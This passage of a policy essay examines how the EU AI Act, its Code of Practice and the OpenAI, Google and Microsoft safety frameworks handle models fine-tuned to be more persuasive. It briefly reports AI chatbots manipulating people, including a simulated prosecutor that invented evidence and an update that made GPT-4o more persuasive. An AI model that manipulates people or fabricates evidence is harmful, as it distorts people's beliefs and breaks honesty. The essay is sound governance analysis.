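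Best-of-n selection fits these rules even less well because it leaves the chatbot's parameters unchanged. The reward model is a modified model, but it may be unclear who modified it. Hackenburg and colleagues made theirs through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the original company is the modifier.

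Lawyers at Technology's Legal Edge object that small fine-tuning runs on open weights can materially change what a model can do. The guidelines leave some room for such cases, because the underlying test is whether the change is significant and the guidelines are not legally binding. But according to the Commission's FAQ, modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", and the law firm CMS concludes in *General-purpose AI models* that modest fine-tuning well below the threshold adds no model-provider duties.

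The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify and that its approach may change. Its priorities for 2026 included reviewing the compute thresholds, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites a report on an internal note.

Lowering the one-third threshold would have a limited effect, because a new provider's duties cover only the modification. For a model like the small Llama, those duties mainly concern documentation and copyright. The provider would have to assess systemic risk only if the original model was already classified as posing such risk or the modified version came to be.

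### What the original developer has to check

The EU relies mainly on the original developer to anticipate modifications that use little compute. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that a developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications would change a model's systemic risk. This implies that developers should be able to foresee the effects of smaller ones.

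The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. Every signatory must consider four named risks, including harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The definition singles out multi-turn conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

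Signatories must test their models with methods at least as good as those available to likely misusers, and the Code gives fine-tuning and prompt engineering as examples. For a developer that releases its weights, this plausibly includes testing how persuasive the model could become with the methods available to a political campaign or a hostile state. The Code doesn't specify how much money such an actor should be assumed to have, but its rules on stolen weights describe attackers who spend up to €1 million on an operation. A manipulator with that much money could afford the human data needed to train a reward model.

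These duties don't apply to the models for which persuasion post-training matters most. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Training Llama-3.1-8B took less than a tenth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission can designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, but only if their capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Llama-3.1-405B is above the threshold, but Meta has not signed the Code, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. Meta must still comply with the Act by other means, though it has until August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025.

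The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### The ban on manipulative techniques

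Article 5 of the AI Act applies regardless of a model's size or who modified it, and it covers people who use an AI system as well as those who sell it. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if those techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

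A chatbot that uses accurate facts to argue for building on the green belt would probably be legal, however persuasive a reward model made it. The ban would be more likely to apply to one that invented evidence, like the simulated prosecutor trained by Wei and colleagues. A regulator would still have to show significant harm, which is difficult when the measured effect is a few points on an opinion scale. The ban therefore covers deception better than persuasiveness, and it can be enforced only if someone discovers the operation.

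The EU revised the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes new restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated child abuse material, along with delays to some other duties.

### OpenAI drops persuasion and partly restores it

OpenAI originally listed persuasion among four risks it tracked in its models, but removed it in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new relative to what 2021 tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

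OpenAI's stated reasons are that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria and that many of its problems need society-wide solutions. The company instead relies on rules for its models' behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures work only on OpenAI's own services.

More than half of GPT-4o's persuasive effect in the UK experiments disappeared within a month, which gives OpenAI's position some support. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argues that persuasion should at least have remained a research category. OpenAI's list of research categories is for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, so failing the criteria doesn't by itself explain why persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI presumably doesn't expect persuasion to contribute to harm that severe.

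The same revision changed how OpenAI treats fine-tuned models. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, criticised the revision for no longer requiring safety tests of these models. Under the new text, a model fine-tuned from one below the "High" danger threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. OpenAI suggests using fine-tuning in its tests when it plans to release a model's weights, but only for the risks it tracks.

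In May 2026, OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework covers the same four risks as the EU Code. It sets out tiers of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with influence operations better than evaluations beforehand.

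That position is hard to reconcile with the Code, which also calls for evaluations. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the Commission's AI Office discussed data from real-world use with signatories in July 2026 as a complement to testing before release.

### Google and Microsoft add it

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the threshold and adds lower warning levels for some other risks, but not for manipulation.

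Google checks new versions of a model after each round of its own post-training, looking at the model's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks. If those have barely changed, Google may not fully reassess the model. But differences in persuasiveness between similarly capable models in the UK experiments suggest that a model can become much more persuasive without becoming more capable in general.

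Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has a similar weakness. Microsoft tracks harmful manipulation, and its in-depth tests include fine-tuning a model to improve the capability being tested. But Microsoft first screens models on skills such as mathematics, software engineering and long-context reasoning. It has also adopted the EU's one-third threshold for screening models that it fine-tunes, so fine-tuning a model for persuasion with little compute would not trigger that check.

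### Whether anyone tests a model trained to persuade

No company seems to have published a test of how persuasive its model becomes after post-training for persuasion. Google has come closest, with experiments that measured participants' attitudes and then randomly assigned them to a model with explicit steering, a model without it, or no AI (Google DeepMind, 2026). The experiments then measured participants' attitudes again, along with their behaviour. The steering was an instruction, so this tested prompting rather than training.

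Developers test more thoroughly for other dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' methods with what the Code requires, and its examples of extra effort include tests for cyberattacks and weapons. The UK experiments remain the clearest public example of post-training models for persuasion and then testing them on people.

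Leaving out this test probably makes little difference for the largest closed models, because the reward model added little to the persuasiveness of company-tuned models in the UK experiments. It matters most for small open models, which the strictest EU duties don't cover.

Cost is a poor reason for a large developer not to test for persuasion added after release. The company could build one reward model and use it to test many chatbots, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

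### Restricting models or restricting their use

People who want tests of fine-tuned versions, or limits on releasing weights, can point out that a developer can't recall released weights or see what others do with them. A test can therefore only influence the decision to release a model if it is done beforehand.

For persuasion, however, limits on new releases would come late. Models as persuasive as the 2024 GPT-4o are already free to download, and Google's framework treats the added risk of a release as low when similar models with few safeguards are available. By that reasoning, a company could almost always justify releasing another persuasive model. A limit would make more sense for a model that was clearly more persuasive than anything already public, but identifying such a model requires the tests that companies haven't published.

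The alternative is to regulate use, disclosure and distribution. The Commission defends its high threshold by arguing that most developers should be able to build on existing models without heavy legal duties. The difficulty of finding an audience also seems to limit persuasion more than model quality does. A social network can look for fake accounts, and an advertising company can check who is paying, without knowing which model wrote the messages.

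Telling people that they are talking to an AI would probably not weaken persuasion much on its own. Participants in the UK experiments knew they might be talking to an AI, and their views still shifted by more than nine points on average. Disclosure is worthwhile for other reasons, such as letting people decide whether to continue the conversation.

Controls on distribution work less well when the persuader already has an audience. A company with a popular chatbot doesn't need fake accounts or advertisements to reach people, and it can change the model with an update. OpenAI's March 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how much more persuasive an update can make a model. There is therefore a stronger case for repeatedly testing developers' own updates than for repeatedly testing open-weight models retrained by small groups. Regulators can also inspect developers more easily.
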